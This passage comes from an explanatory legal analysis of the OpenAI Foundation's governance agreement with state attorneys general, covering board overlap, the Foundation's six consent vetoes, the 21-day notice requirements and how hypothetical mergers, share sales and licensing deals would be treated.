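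Paragraph 13 of the MOU gives the Foundation some of the resources it would need. OpenAI Group must provide reasonable access to its advanced research, models, other technology and employees, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The company can't end this agreement without the Foundation's written consent. These terms are generous, but the board has to be willing to ask for help, and a committee that relied on OpenAI's own employees would be asking them to find fault with their employer's work.

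### Nearly the same people on both boards

The main objection to the arrangement is about who sits on the Foundation's board. It had eight directors at closing, including Altman, and all except Kolter were also directors of OpenAI Group. If OpenAI Group's board made a decision that harmed the mission, seven of the eight people with the power to correct it would have been on the board that made it. Transformer added that the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman".

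In *Our structure*, OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, since directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is doing, while a board entirely of outsiders would depend on management to tell them. The mission-only rule also removes the legal conflict from safety decisions, because a director making them must put the mission first in both roles.

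Decisions such as setting a price or choosing a business partner are harder, because OpenAI Group's directors must weigh the stockholders' interests against the mission. When the same people act as directors of the Foundation, they must further the mission and have no such duty to those stockholders. Not For Private Gain doubted that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles apart, and it wanted OpenAI's public reports to describe how they did so.

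The attorneys general required several safeguards against this problem. The most important is Kolter's position, because he has no duty to the company's stockholders but still sees what the company's board sees. But he has no vote at the company and only one at the Foundation. The MOU also doesn't stop the other members of his committee from sitting on the company's board, so people with both roles could outvote him on the committee as well.

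Under California's terms, the second Foundation-only director, due by 28 October 2026, had to have already been a Foundation director when the parties signed the MOU. OpenAI planned for one of its existing directors to give up a seat on the company's board and become a non-voting observer there, as Kolter had. Not For Private Gain expressed hope for a new, independent director with expertise in the Foundation's safety role. Recruiting one would be useful but would not by itself meet California's condition.

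Two directors are better than one, because a lone dissenter is easy to isolate. But if the Foundation's board had eight members and decided by majority vote, the two would still need to persuade three colleagues who also sat on the company's board.

Directors with seats on both boards must also take annual training on their duties. According to the MOU, the training is meant to ensure that "their duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests". The law is more complicated, because as directors of OpenAI Group they must consider private interests in most decisions. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so an employee of the company helps teach the Foundation's directors when to put the charity first. The training may help a conscientious director notice a conflict, but it won't do much about a director who has already decided which interests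 to favor.

The last safeguard requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Independent directors can't be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that might compromise their judgment. Only independent directors may sit on the company's audit, pay and nominating committees, which keeps Altman off all three. OpenAI counted every Foundation director except Altman as independent, so by its count six of the company's seven directors already qualified.

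This protects the company's board from domination by management, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the two boards. A director with no ties to Altman still has to consider the stockholders' interests when acting for OpenAI Group. The company's board also decides who counts as independent. Not For Private Gain raised concerns that some directors OpenAI called independent had links to it through other organisations, and urged the attorneys general to check the board's judgments.

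These terms ensure that some people at the Foundation have no duty to investors and receive enough information to warn others of problems. They don't require these people to be a majority. Weissman, of Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". He overlooks Altman's dismissal in November 2023, but it was quickly reversed, so it is weak evidence that the nonprofit has imposed its values.

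### Outside buyers and the company's own leaders

The overlap matters much less when the threat comes from outside. If a hostile buyer acquired every ordinary share that the Foundation didn't own, it would have 74% of the votes and could remove two directors a year, but it couldn't appoint anyone. The Foundation could also use its separate veto rights to block a merger. Its directors could have a reason to turn the buyer away whether they cared most about humanity, OpenAI Group or their own seats.

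Protection against OpenAI's own leadership depends on whether the Foundation's directors are willing to use their powers against people they work with. Not For Private Gain argued that if most of them were loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint and remove the company's directors would chiefly strengthen them against large investors such as Microsoft. Those investors could still sell their shares or try to remove a couple of directors each year, but they couldn't install a board that would change the company's management.

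In May, the campaigners had suggested a power to fire executives, but the October conditions don't include it. The Foundation has to work through the directors of OpenAI Group, and the company's bylaws seem to make that harder. Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, firing the chief executive takes two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the charity's board could do it. The newsletter was reporting an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and an expert witness for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

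Schizer calculated that Altman would need the support of only two other directors to keep his job, but under the rule as reported, he appears to need three. Six of the seven directors at closing were not employees, so four of them would have to vote to fire Altman, and three could block his removal. Either way, a minority of the company's board could keep him in office.

The Foundation could get round this by replacing the directors who supported Altman and having the new board vote again. But it would first need a majority of its own board, where Altman also has a seat. Most of the other members serve on both boards, so they would be voting on whether to remove their own colleagues.

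## October 2025: which deals need consent and which need notice

Replacing directors is a slow way to stop a merger, because the old board may have signed the contract before the new one meets. So the Foundation can also veto six actions by OpenAI Group, which needs its prior written approval for them under paragraph 7 of the MOU that the California Attorney General's Office signed. Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes. Not For Private Gain matches these terms to paragraphs 5 and 17 of Delaware's Statement of No Objection.

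The Foundation holds the veto, and the attorneys general have no vote on how the Foundation uses it. They are entitled to advance notice of only some of its decisions. For example, the Foundation could approve the sale of a large division without giving them 21 days' notice, as long as the sale didn't amount to a change of control.

### The Foundation's six vetoes

OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's approval to:

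1. amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines, the written rules on how its board works;
2. amend any part of Article III of its certificate of incorporation, which states the mission;
3. agree to or complete a Deemed Liquidation Event (roughly, a sale of the company) or a sale of material assets;
4. issue more Class N stock;
5. create or issue any other stock that can vote on the election of directors, with exceptions for a class called Class B common stock;
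6. change its certificate or bylaws in a way that does disproportionate harm to the rights of the Class N holder.

In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain traces these rights to Article IV of the certificate, and much of paragraph 7 is quoted from the company's documents. The Foundation has all six rights only as long as it holds the Class N stock. The rights restrict only OpenAI Group, and nothing in paragraph 7 stops the Foundation from selling its own ordinary shares.

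The Foundation's veto over the governance guidelines is fairly modest. Paragraph 16 requires "robust" guidelines but leaves their content to OpenAI. The Foundation can stop the company's board from weakening them, but the attorneys general set no minimum that both boards must respect.

Not For Private Gain cites Article III, titled "Public Benefit", as the source of both the mission and the rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The veto covers "any provision" of the article, so OpenAI Group can't delete or narrow the safety rule on its own.

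The Foundation's vetoes over new Class N stock and new voting stock protect its right to appoint directors. If OpenAI Group could issue Class N shares to an investor, the Foundation might have to share that right. Giving another class of stock a vote on directors could have the same effect, so the Foundation can veto that too, whether the shares are new or already exist.

The exceptions for Class B stock are puzzling, because the rule is about stock that votes on directors and only Class N stock can choose directors. The exceptions let OpenAI Group authorise more Class B shares without consent and issue them in an acquisition "or similar transaction", for example to pay the owners of a company it buys. The drafters may just have been cautious, or Class B shares may carry a related vote, such as the stockholders' vote to remove directors, that the drafters thought might fall under the rule.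 They probably didn't mean to let Class B holders elect directors, because that would contradict paragraph 2.

Issuing Class B shares to investors for cash is not among the listed exceptions. If Class B stock falls under the rule, a funding round that used it would need the Foundation's approval.

The veto over harmful charter and bylaw changes applies only to a change that would "disproportionately and adversely affect" the Foundation's rights as the Class N holder. It doesn't cover a change that reduces every stockholder's rights equally, or one that hurts the Foundation only as an ordinary stockholder.

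If OpenAI Group raised the reported threshold for firing its chief executive from two-thirds of the non-employee directors to all of them, the Foundation would find it harder to remove a chief executive it distrusted. Its Class N stock would still carry the same rights as before. The Foundation could argue that a right to choose directors is worth less if those directors can't act. The company would have the stronger argument on the wording, which protects the holder's rights but not their practical value.

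The same veto covers changes made "by way of merger". Without those words, the company could avoid the veto by replacing its charter through a merger instead of formally amending it.

### Deemed Liquidation Events and sales of material assets

In a takeover, the Foundation would rely mainly on its veto over Deemed Liquidation Events and asset sales. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's approval before it can "enter into any definitive agreement" for such a deal, which normally means a binding contract. The company can hold talks with a buyer, and probably sign a non-binding letter of intent, without approval, but it can't sign a merger agreement and seek approval later. If it somehow reached closing without approval, it would need approval then. Once the Foundation has approved the agreement, however, it has no second veto at closing.

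"Deemed Liquidation Event" is a standard term in the charters of companies that venture capitalists fund. These investors usually hold preferred stock, which entitles them to get their money back before common stockholders receive anything if the company winds up. The charter treats certain deals as a winding-up so that the investors have the same priority when someone buys the company. The usual definition covers two types of deal:

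- a merger that leaves the company's existing stockholders without a majority of the votes in the combined company;
- a sale or exclusive licence of all, or substantially all, of the company's assets.

Paragraph 7 of the MOU uses the term "Deemed Liquidation Event" but leaves its definition to OpenAI Group's certificate. Many charters let a set majority of the preferred stockholders decide that a particular deal will not count as one. That is sensible when the decision affects only the investors' own priority in getting paid. But if OpenAI Group's certificate includes such a provision, the investors' decision could also remove the deal from the Foundation's veto.

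When a company goes public, its preferred stock normally converts into common stock, and it often adopts a new charter that no longer mentions Deemed Liquidation Events. Paragraph 7 gives the Foundation its vetoes for as long as it holds Class N stock, with no exception for conversion of the preferred stock, which suggests that the parties expected the merger veto to survive. But whether the definition of a Deemed Liquidation Event survives depends on how the certificate frames it. A general definition would outlast the preferred stock. If the definition applied only while preferred shares were outstanding, the Foundation's veto would cover a term that no longer had a definition in effect.

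Even then, the Foundation could argue that removing the definition would itself harm the Class N holder and so require its consent. It could also veto a merger that disproportionately harmed its Class N rights, and it would still have its separate veto over the sale of material assets. A merger that fell outside all these protections would probably have to leave the Class N stock and its rights intact, in which case the Foundation would still appoint the directors.

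The veto over material assets covers more than the usual definition of a Deemed Liquidation Event, because a sale can be material without including substantially all assets. The parties set no percentage or dollar threshold for materiality. They agreed only to measure it against OpenAI Group and its subsidiaries "taken as a whole", so the same sale becomes easier to call immaterial as the company grows. A $10 billion division would have been 2% of OpenAI Group's value at closing, but about 1.2% at the $852 billion valuation that Not For Private Gain reports for March 2026.

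Price may also be a poor guide to what matters for the mission. The team that tests models for dangerous abilities might be sold for very little, while the weights of an unreleased model (the numbers that encode what it has learned) could be the most important thing the company owns. The veto also applies to a "sale", and an exclusive licence could give another company most of a model's commercial value without being one. Such a licence might need consent only if it was large enough to count as a Deemed Liquidation Event.

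### What the Foundation must tell the attorneys general

Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to notify California's attorney general before consenting to:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- any change to the company's mission as its certificate states it;
- an amendment to the certificate that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or otherwise reduce the rights of the Class N shares "in any material respect";
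- a move of the Foundation's or OpenAI Group's headquarters out of California.

The 21 days are counted back from the Foundation's consent. Since OpenAI Group needs that consent before it signs a merger agreement, the attorney general should hear about the merger at least three weeks before signing. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* describes the notice as a chance to review a transaction before it closes. Under California's wording, that chance comes before signing, which can be months before a large merger closes.

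The early notice lets the attorney general raise objections before OpenAI Group has any obligation to a buyer. It is awkward for the parties, who need nearly final terms to give a proper notice and then have to wait three weeks to sign. In that time, the news might leak or another bidder might appear.

Under paragraph 20, a notice must include "all material facts" that the attorney general needs for a full evaluation. A notice that leaves out required information is "incomplete and not deemed filed". A complete notice counts as filed when it reaches the attorney general's office during normal business hours. One that arrives after 5 p.m. on a business day, or on a weekend or holiday, counts as filed on the next business day. The attorney general can also ask for further information that is material to the review, and the Foundation must supply it promptly.

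The parties didn't address whether a request for more information pauses the 21 days, and a request alone probably doesn't. But if the Foundation should have included the information in its original notice, the 21 days never started. This gives the attorney general's office some leverage, because the Foundation can rarely be certain that it has included every material fact. A careful board would ask the office to confirm that the notice was complete, although the MOU doesn't oblige the office to answer.

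The attorney general has sole discretion to hire experts or consultants to review "material transactions" that require notice. The Foundation, rather than OpenAI Group, must pay the office's actual, reasonable and direct costs, including administrative costs. The total can't exceed what is reasonable and necessary for the review, and the office must try to avoid unnecessary duplication.

Without outside experts, 21 days would be very little time. Jennings spent more than a year on the 2025 restructuring, even with outside help. An office that learned of a merger only from the notice would have only days to find people who could value the company and read the contracts. Paragraph 18 may help a little. It requires senior OpenAI Group staff to be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and they might mention a deal before the formal notice arrives.

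### An example with a missing document

Suppose a buyer wants to merge with OpenAI Group, and the Foundation emails a notice to California's attorney general at 5:30 p.m. on Friday 5 March 2027. If the notice were complete, it would count as filed on Monday 8 March, and the Foundation could consent to the merger from Monday 29 March.

But the Foundation has left out a side agreement that would let the buyer choose some of the directors. On 15 March, a lawyer in the attorney general's office sees a reference to the agreement and asks for it. The Foundation sends it at 11 a.m. on Wednesday 17 March. The notice is now complete and counts as filed that day, so the earliest date for consent moves to Wednesday 7 April, nine days later than planned.

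| Date | What happens | Effect on the 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 5 March, 5:30 p.m. | The Foundation sends the notice without the side agreement | None, because the notice is incomplete |
| Monday 8 March | A complete notice would have counted as filed | None |
| Monday 15 March | The office asks for the side agreement | None |
| Wednesday 17 March, 11 a.m. | The Foundation sends the side agreement | The period starts |
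| Wednesday 7 April | 21 days have passed | The Foundation can consent |

This assumes that the Foundation can complete a notice by sending the missing document, without starting again, that nothing else material is missing, and that a notice filed on a Wednesday allows consent on the Wednesday three weeks later. A cautious lawyer might wait one more day.

The mistake would matter much more if nobody noticed it until after the Foundation consented. Suppose the Foundation consented on 29 March and the side agreement came to light in May. Because the March notice was never "deemed filed", the Foundation would have consented to a change of control without giving valid notice.

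### Notice is not approval

The MOU doesn't require the attorney general's approval, so in this example the Foundation could consent to the merger on 7 April whether the office had objected in writing or had not replied within the 21 days. To stop the deal, the attorney general would have to persuade the Foundation's directors or go to court.

Neither paragraph 19 nor paragraph 20 requires the attorney general to determine anything, although under paragraph 20 the Foundation must cover the cost of "reviewing, evaluating, and making the determination". The word "determination" would suit a process in which an official approves or rejects a deal, but one word in a clause about expenses is a weak basis for inferring a veto that the parties could easily have written down.

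The decision therefore stays with the Foundation's board, most of whose members also sat on OpenAI Group's board at closing. They could first approve a merger as directors of the company and then consent to it as directors of the charity. Paragraph 5 requires them to act in support of the mission when they act as the charity's directors. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that this duty partly makes up for the overlap, because it gives the attorneys general a continuing way to enforce the mission. During the notice period, the attorneys general can ask how the directors think a deal meets that duty.

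The MOU doesn't require the Foundation to publish its notices or consents. Not For Private Gain has asked the Foundation to publish its written approval if OpenAI's planned stock market listing involves any of the six actions.

### Where the two lists come apart

The table below compares the Foundation's consent rights with the notice duty. The Delaware paragraph numbers come from Not For Private Gain's comparison of the two documents. "Both offices" means the change appears to trigger notice in both states.

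| Trigger | Who decides | Who gets advance notice | Source paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the governance guidelines | OpenAI Group, with the Foundation's consent | Neither office | MOU 7; Delaware 5 |
| Change to the mission in Article III | OpenAI Group, with the Foundation's consent | Both offices | MOU 7, 19; Delaware 5, 17 |
| Other change to Article III | OpenAI Group, with the Foundation's consent | Apparently neither office | MOU 7; Delaware 5 |
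| Deemed Liquidation Event | OpenAI Group, with the Foundation's consent | Both offices, if control changes | MOU 7, 19; Delaware 5, 17 |
| Sale of material assets | OpenAI Group, with the Foundation's consent | Both offices, but only if control changes | MOU 7, 19; Delaware 5, 17 |
| New Class N shares or other new voting stock | OpenAI Group, with the Foundation's consent, apart from the Class B exceptions | Both offices, if control changes or a charter amendment materially reduces Class N rights | MOU 7, 19; Delaware 5, 17 |
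| Charter change that harms Class N disproportionately | OpenAI Group, with the Foundation's consent | Both offices, if the reduction in rights is material | MOU 7, 19; Delaware 5, 17 |
| Bylaw change that harms Class N disproportionately | OpenAI Group, with the Foundation's consent | Neither office, unless control changes | MOU 7; Delaware 5 |
| Foundation gives up its Class N stock | The Foundation | Both offices, if this counts as consenting to a change of control | MOU 2, 19; Delaware 1, 17 |
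| Headquarters leaves California | The Foundation for its own; OpenAI Group for the company's, with no listed veto | California only | MOU 1, 19 |

Not For Private Gain calls the mission-only rule the most important condition. OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's consent to delete it from Article III. But deleting it wouldn't change the company's stated mission, and the rule isn't a right attached to the Class N shares, so on a literal reading, the Foundation could agree without giving 21 days' notice.

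The deletion would still conflict with paragraph 8, which describes the rule as part of the certificate. But the attorney general might learn of the deletion only after the company had filed the amendment. A prudent Foundation would give notice anyway, and could expect a hostile response from the attorney general if it didn't.

Another gap is that paragraph 19 mentions only amendments to the certificate, although the Foundation can veto bylaw changes that disproportionately harm its Class N rights. This may not matter often, because in most companies the certificate contains the basic rights of the shares. But the attorneys general could miss a bylaw change to how the Foundation exercises a right, such as how quickly the company must seat a director the Foundation has appointed.

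The Foundation could also change the mission in its own certificate without triggering paragraph 19. But paragraph 3 requires OpenAI Group's mission to be identical to the Foundation's. If OpenAI Group then changed its mission to match, the Foundation would have to notify the attorneys general before consenting.

The Foundation must give notice before "consenting" to a headquarters move by OpenAI Group, but such a move isn't among the six actions that need its consent. If the company's board moved the headquarters without asking, OpenAI could argue that the Foundation had consented to nothing and so owed no notice. A court would probably resist that reading, since it would leave this notice requirement with almost no effect on OpenAI Group. Both organisations also promised in paragraph 1 to keep their headquarters in California, subject to their boards' duties and the Foundation's ability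 to advance the mission.

The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the Safety and Security Committee's authority, but this notice has no 21-day minimum, so the Foundation could arguably comply by writing the day before a change. Paragraph 20 also provides for paid experts only for transactions under the 21-day rule, so the office might have to review a change to the committee at its own expense.

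### What "change of control" might mean

"Change of control" is the broadest notice trigger, and the MOU doesn't define it. In many contracts, it means someone has acquired more than half of a company's voting shares.

Paragraph 2 suggests a different test because it bases the Foundation's control on the Class N stock. Under that test, control would change only when the Foundation lost that stock or its power to appoint directors. This fits OpenAI's structure better, but the change-of-control trigger would then overlap heavily with the one for charter amendments that end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. Courts generally prefer a reading that gives each part of an agreement its own effect, so they might decide that a change of control also includes some mergers or share sales that don't change the text of the Class N rights.

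In their May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers treated any sale of the company as one type of change of control, which supports a fairly broad meaning of the term. But under paragraph 25, the MOU contains all the terms the parties agreed on, and no other understanding binds them. The attorney general might use the letter to help interpret an unclear phrase, but couldn't enforce it as an extra promise.

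Even if "change of control" were defined broadly, the notice requirement would still depend on the Foundation "consenting" to the deal. The Foundation has no veto over a private sale of ordinary shares from one investor to another, so it might not have to give notice of such a sale, however many shares the buyer acquired.

The phrase "in any material respect" also leaves room for argument. Losing the veto over mergers would obviously be a material reduction in the Class N rights, but a company that wanted to move quickly might argue that losing the veto over the governance guidelines would not be. The Foundation would have to judge first, because the attorney general can't assess a change that nobody has reported. When in doubt, it would be safer for the Foundation to give notice, since that would only mean waiting three weeks and paying some expert fees.

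### California's ordinary rules for charities

Section 5913 of California's Corporations Code already requires a charity to notify the attorney general in writing 20 days before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets. The charity doesn't have to give notice if the deal is part of its usual activities or the attorney general waives the requirement. The MOU's waiting period is one day longer, and its paragraph 19 mainly covers changes at the company the charity controls, rather than deals involving the charity's own property.

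This difference matters if the Foundation sells its ordinary shares. A California charity with almost all its wealth in one company would have to give notice before selling its whole stake. Paragraph 19 has no such requirement, and selling those shares would not change control.

Section 5913 doesn't appear to fill the gap, because it belongs to the part of the Code that governs charities formed under California law, and the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. The charity-supervision Act that the MOU cites does cover out-of-state charities, but that doesn't make every rule for California corporations apply to Delaware ones.

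California has a much stricter rule for healthcare. Under sections 5914 and following, a nonprofit that operates or controls a hospital or similar facility needs the attorney general's written consent before it sells a material amount of its assets to a for-profit buyer or transfers control of them. The attorney general can refuse consent or attach conditions to it. If the attorney general doesn't respond, the nonprofit can't proceed, whereas the Foundation can go ahead once its 21 days are over.

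These sections wouldn't apply to the Foundation's control of OpenAI Group because they cover health facilities and are also written for nonprofits formed in California. The Foundation's grants for health research don't make it a hospital operator.

Bonta could have sought a similar approval right by agreement, since the MOU contains many duties that no statute imposes. OpenAI might have resisted, because investors would have had to consider whether a future attorney general, who holds elected office, might block a sale for political reasons. But without that right, only the charity's own directors have to agree to a change of control at OpenAI, and the public lacks the protection it has in nonprofit hospital sales, where an official outside the deal must also agree.

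### How Delaware's terms differ

Not For Private Gain finds no difference between California and Delaware on the Foundation's six vetoes. It also reports that both states require 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or an amendment that reduces the Class N rights. Both allow the attorney general to hire experts at the Foundation's expense, under paragraph 20 in California and paragraph 18 in Delaware.

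The clearest difference is that only California has a headquarters trigger. Delaware had little reason to ask for one, because the Foundation would still be a Delaware corporation if its staff moved from San Francisco to Texas. For California, a move could weaken the state's practical hold on OpenAI and take jobs elsewhere. California's list does not refer to the opposite case, in which the Foundation stayed in San Francisco but tried to reincorporate outside Delaware.

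In its press release, the Delaware Department of Justice described its notice right more loosely than either document does, as "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance". A reader might take that to include a new bylaw on firing the chief executive or a change to the conflict-of-interest guidelines. Not For Private Gain describes narrower triggers, and a press release can't add to them.

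The filing rules in California's paragraph 20 follow a California regulation and apply only to notices to that state's attorney general, so a notice that counts as filed in California may not count as filed in Delaware. When the Foundation must notify both states, it has to meet each office's requirements separately and wait until both notice periods have ended.

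## How particular deals would be treated

Nobody has yet tested the consent and notice terms on a real takeover. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reported no known event that would have triggered the notice duty, and no known amendment to OpenAI Group's certificate since the restructuring. This section applies California's wording to nine hypothetical deals, but the campaigners' comparison suggests that Delaware's terms would give the same answers.

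### Hypothetical 1: another company acquires OpenAI Group

Suppose a large technology company agrees to buy OpenAI Group in a merger, paying cash for every share. Under Delaware law, OpenAI Group's board must approve the merger agreement, and then holders of a majority of the voting shares must vote for it. The Foundation chooses the board, but its 26% of the ordinary shares wouldn't be enough to defeat the merger in a stockholder vote.

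The Foundation would rely on its vetoes instead. A cash merger fits the usual definition of a Deemed Liquidation Event, since the old stockholders would have no votes in the combined company. This assumes OpenAI Group's certificate uses the usual definition, which is an inference, but the merger would need the Foundation's consent either way. It would also cancel the Class N stock, and the Foundation can veto a merger that disproportionately harms its Class N rights. The need for consent is as close to certain as any answer here.

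An acquisition of the whole company would also require notice. The MOU doesn't define "change of control", but a buyer's owning every share and appointing every director would meet any sensible definition.

If OpenAI Group were instead the buyer, and acquired a chip designer with new Class B shares amounting to 5% of the enlarged company, it would need no consent and the attorneys general would get no notice. Paragraph 7 expressly lets OpenAI Group issue Class B stock in an acquisition, and the Foundation's rights would not change. The purchase would look like a sale of OpenAI Group itself only if the target's owners ended up with most of the votes.

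### Hypothetical 2: OpenAI Group sells a large business unit

Suppose OpenAI Group is worth $852 billion and sells its business-software division for $100 billion. That is almost 12% of the company, so the Foundation would almost certainly have to approve it as a sale of material assets. If the price were $5 billion, or 0.6%, it would be unclear whether the Foundation had to approve the sale.

The attorneys general probably wouldn't get notice of either sale. Paragraph 19 covers a change of control "of the PBC", and the Foundation would still appoint the company's directors after the sale of a division.

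If OpenAI Group sold every model, product and contract it had and kept the cash, the Foundation would have to consent but would still control OpenAI Group. Read literally, paragraph 19 would therefore not require notice of the sale. A court would probably reject that reading, because the buyer would have taken over everything the attorneys general wanted the Foundation to control. This is an inference about how a court would treat an undefined phrase, and it gets weaker as OpenAI Group keeps more of the business.

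Ordinary stockholders might not get a vote either. Delaware law gives them one on a sale of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets, which the state's courts usually take to mean nearly everything. So OpenAI Group could probably sell a third of its business with only the approval of two boards that have mostly the same members.

### Hypothetical 3: a tender offer for most of the ordinary shares

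In a tender offer, a buyer offers to buy shares directly from stockholders. Suppose a rival acquires 60% of OpenAI Group's ordinary shares this way, all from investors and employees.

The Foundation couldn't veto a purchase of OpenAI Group shares from other shareholders, because OpenAI Group wouldn't be a party to it. Notice to the attorney general probably wouldn't be required, because the Foundation would still appoint the directors and wouldn't have consented to anything. The case for requiring notice would be somewhat stronger if the Foundation sold its own shares to the same buyer, since it could then be said to have agreed to the result.

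The buyer would get less control for its money than it would at an ordinary company. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, cite a provision in the certificate that gives the Foundation a majority of the votes in director elections as long as it owns one Class N share. The buyer could at most remove some directors. According to Not For Private Gain, this takes two-thirds of all the stockholders' votes, which a holder of 60% wouldn't have. Fried and Reiter read the same article as requiring two-thirds of the shares that the Foundation doesn't hold. On that reading, about 49% of all the shares would be enough, based on shareholdings at the closing, and this buyer could remove up to a third of the board each year on its own. They still think the power has "little bite", because the Foundation could immediately choose the replacements.

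OpenAI Group's board could also resist the offer. Delaware courts let directors defend a company against a hostile bid if they have reasonable grounds to see a threat and their response is proportionate. The usual defence is a "poison pill", which lets every other stockholder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set percentage. If those new shares could vote on directors, OpenAI Group might need the Foundation's approval to adopt the pill, depending on the class of stock.

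A Delaware statute can also make a buyer of 15% or more of a listed company's voting stock wait three years before merging with it, unless the board or enough of the other stockholders agree. OpenAI Group needs this protection less than most companies do, because the Foundation could veto a later merger for as long as it held the Class N stock.

This kind of offer is more plausible after a listing, because private companies usually restrict who can buy their shares. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* mentions ownership restrictions in OpenAI Group's certificate.

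### Hypothetical 4: funding rounds that dilute the Foundation

Suppose OpenAI Group raises money three times, and each time the new shares make up 10% of the enlarged company. If the Foundation buys none of them, its 26% stake falls to 23.4%, then 21.1%, then 19%. This dilution doesn't give the Foundation a veto over the rounds, and the Foundation doesn't have to tell the attorneys general about it. The MOU is clear on both points as long as the new shares carry no vote on directors.

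If the shares do carry such a vote, the Foundation must approve them, subject to the exceptions for Class B stock. The provision that Fried and Reiter cite may explain why those exceptions exist. If the Foundation has only a *majority* of the votes for directors, other shares may also vote but always be outvoted. Selling Class B shares for cash would then probably need the Foundation's approval, even though the sale couldn't make it lose an election. This inference is tentative because it rests on a short description of the certificate.

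Investors might also ask for influence through a contract. Since August 2024, Delaware law has allowed a company to promise its stockholders that it will get their approval before taking certain actions, as long as the promise doesn't conflict with its certificate. For example, an investor might offer $30 billion on condition that OpenAI Group not replace its chief executive without the investor's agreement. The Foundation can veto harmful changes to the certificate and bylaws, but paragraph 7 doesn't mention contracts like this one. The company probably wouldn't need the Foundation's consent, and the attorneys general probably wouldn't get notice, unless the investor's rights were broad enough to amount to control.

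### Hypothetical 5: the Foundation sells its ordinary shares and keeps Class N

If the Foundation sold its whole 26% stake to pay for grants, it would not need approval under the MOU or have to give 21 days' notice, because neither paragraph 7 nor paragraph 19 covers the sale. Bracy and Aguilar warn prospective investors that the Foundation could sell "at any time" and still control the board.

The effect of a share sale on the removal of directors depends on which reading of the removal article is correct. If Not For Private Gain is right, selling the shares would make it easier for other stockholders to remove directors whom the Foundation supports. If Fried and Reiter are right, the Foundation's ordinary shares never counted in that vote, so it would lose no protection by selling them.

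Stockholders might reasonably dislike having a controller with no money in the company, but the sale might be better for the mission. A Foundation that owned no ordinary shares would have much less to gain from a hurried product release, although it would still benefit from fast growth through its warrant.

The directors would still have to get a fair price and use the money for the charity's purpose. These duties would matter even more if the Foundation gave shares away. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% stake, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't explained where its own 5% would come from. If OpenAI Group issued new shares, all existing holders would be diluted in the same proportion, and the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 24.7%. If the Foundation gave up its own shares instead, its stake would fall to 21%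 and the other investors would lose nothing. At a valuation of $852 billion, the charity would be giving away about $43 billion. The attorneys general would have good reason to object, but paragraph 19 wouldn't entitle them to advance notice.

### Hypothetical 6: OpenAI Group lists its shares

OpenAI Group has already begun the paperwork for a stock market listing, which neither paragraph 7 nor paragraph 19 mentions. Selling ordinary shares to the public, for example on the New York Stock Exchange, would dilute the Foundation in the same way as a private round and wouldn't by itself require consent or notice.

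Preparing to list would probably require the Foundation's consent at some point. The exchange requires listed companies to adopt and publish governance guidelines that cover certain subjects. OpenAI Group might have to amend its guidelines to comply, and every amendment needs the Foundation's approval. Companies also tend to rewrite their certificates of incorporation before they list. The Foundation would have to approve any rewrite that changed Article III, gave an existing class of shares new votes on directors, or disproportionately harmed the Foundation's Class N rights.

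Whether the Foundation would have to give notice of a listing depends on the terms. If the bankers wanted the Class N rights to end after ten years, the Foundation would have to notify both attorneys general before agreeing. Even a trillion-dollar listing wouldn't require notice if it left the mission and the Class N rights unchanged.

OpenAI Group might put a new parent company above itself before listing. Delaware allows some such reorganisations without a stockholder vote if the stockholders receive matching shares in the parent. Without a matching Class N share, the Foundation would lose control, because the parent's board would choose OpenAI Group's directors. A reorganisation that left out the Class N share should need both consent and notice. Even with a matching share, the attorneys general would want OpenAI to confirm in writing that its promises about "the PBC" applied to the parent,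 where the important decisions would be made. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive both a listing and any later rearrangement of the share classes.

### Hypothetical 7: a licence and a mass hiring

Suppose a technology company pays OpenAI Group $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its models and hires its chief executive and most of its researchers, but buys no shares. Microsoft made a similar deal with the AI start-up Inflection in March 2024, licensing its models and hiring most of its staff.

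OpenAI Group would still own the models, so the licence isn't a sale. Its employees aren't assets it could sell, and California law generally lets them leave to work for a competitor. The Foundation probably couldn't veto the licence or the hiring under the wording of paragraph 7. It could argue that the two together amounted to a takeover, but Delaware courts don't usually apply the rules for mergers to a different kind of transaction just because the result is similar. They also tend to read the special rights of a class of stock narrowly. The Foundation might be able to veto an exclusive licence of nearly all of OpenAI Group's assets, because the usual definition of a Deemed Liquidation Event covers it.

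The Safety and Security Committee might be able to block the licence if it involved handing over model weights, because the transfer would raise a security question and the committee has an approval right over the company's actions on security. Fried and Reiter think many AI projects involve such questions, which could give the committee a veto over a wide range of decisions. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract that creates this right. The attorneys general wouldn't get 21 days' notice in any case, because the Foundation would still control what was left of OpenAI Group.

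In November 2023, this kind of exodus nearly happened without a deal. After the charity's board fired Altman, Microsoft announced that he and Greg Brockman, who had chaired the board, would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. According to Fried and Reiter, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The board gave in within days, although the charity had full legal control of the business at the time.

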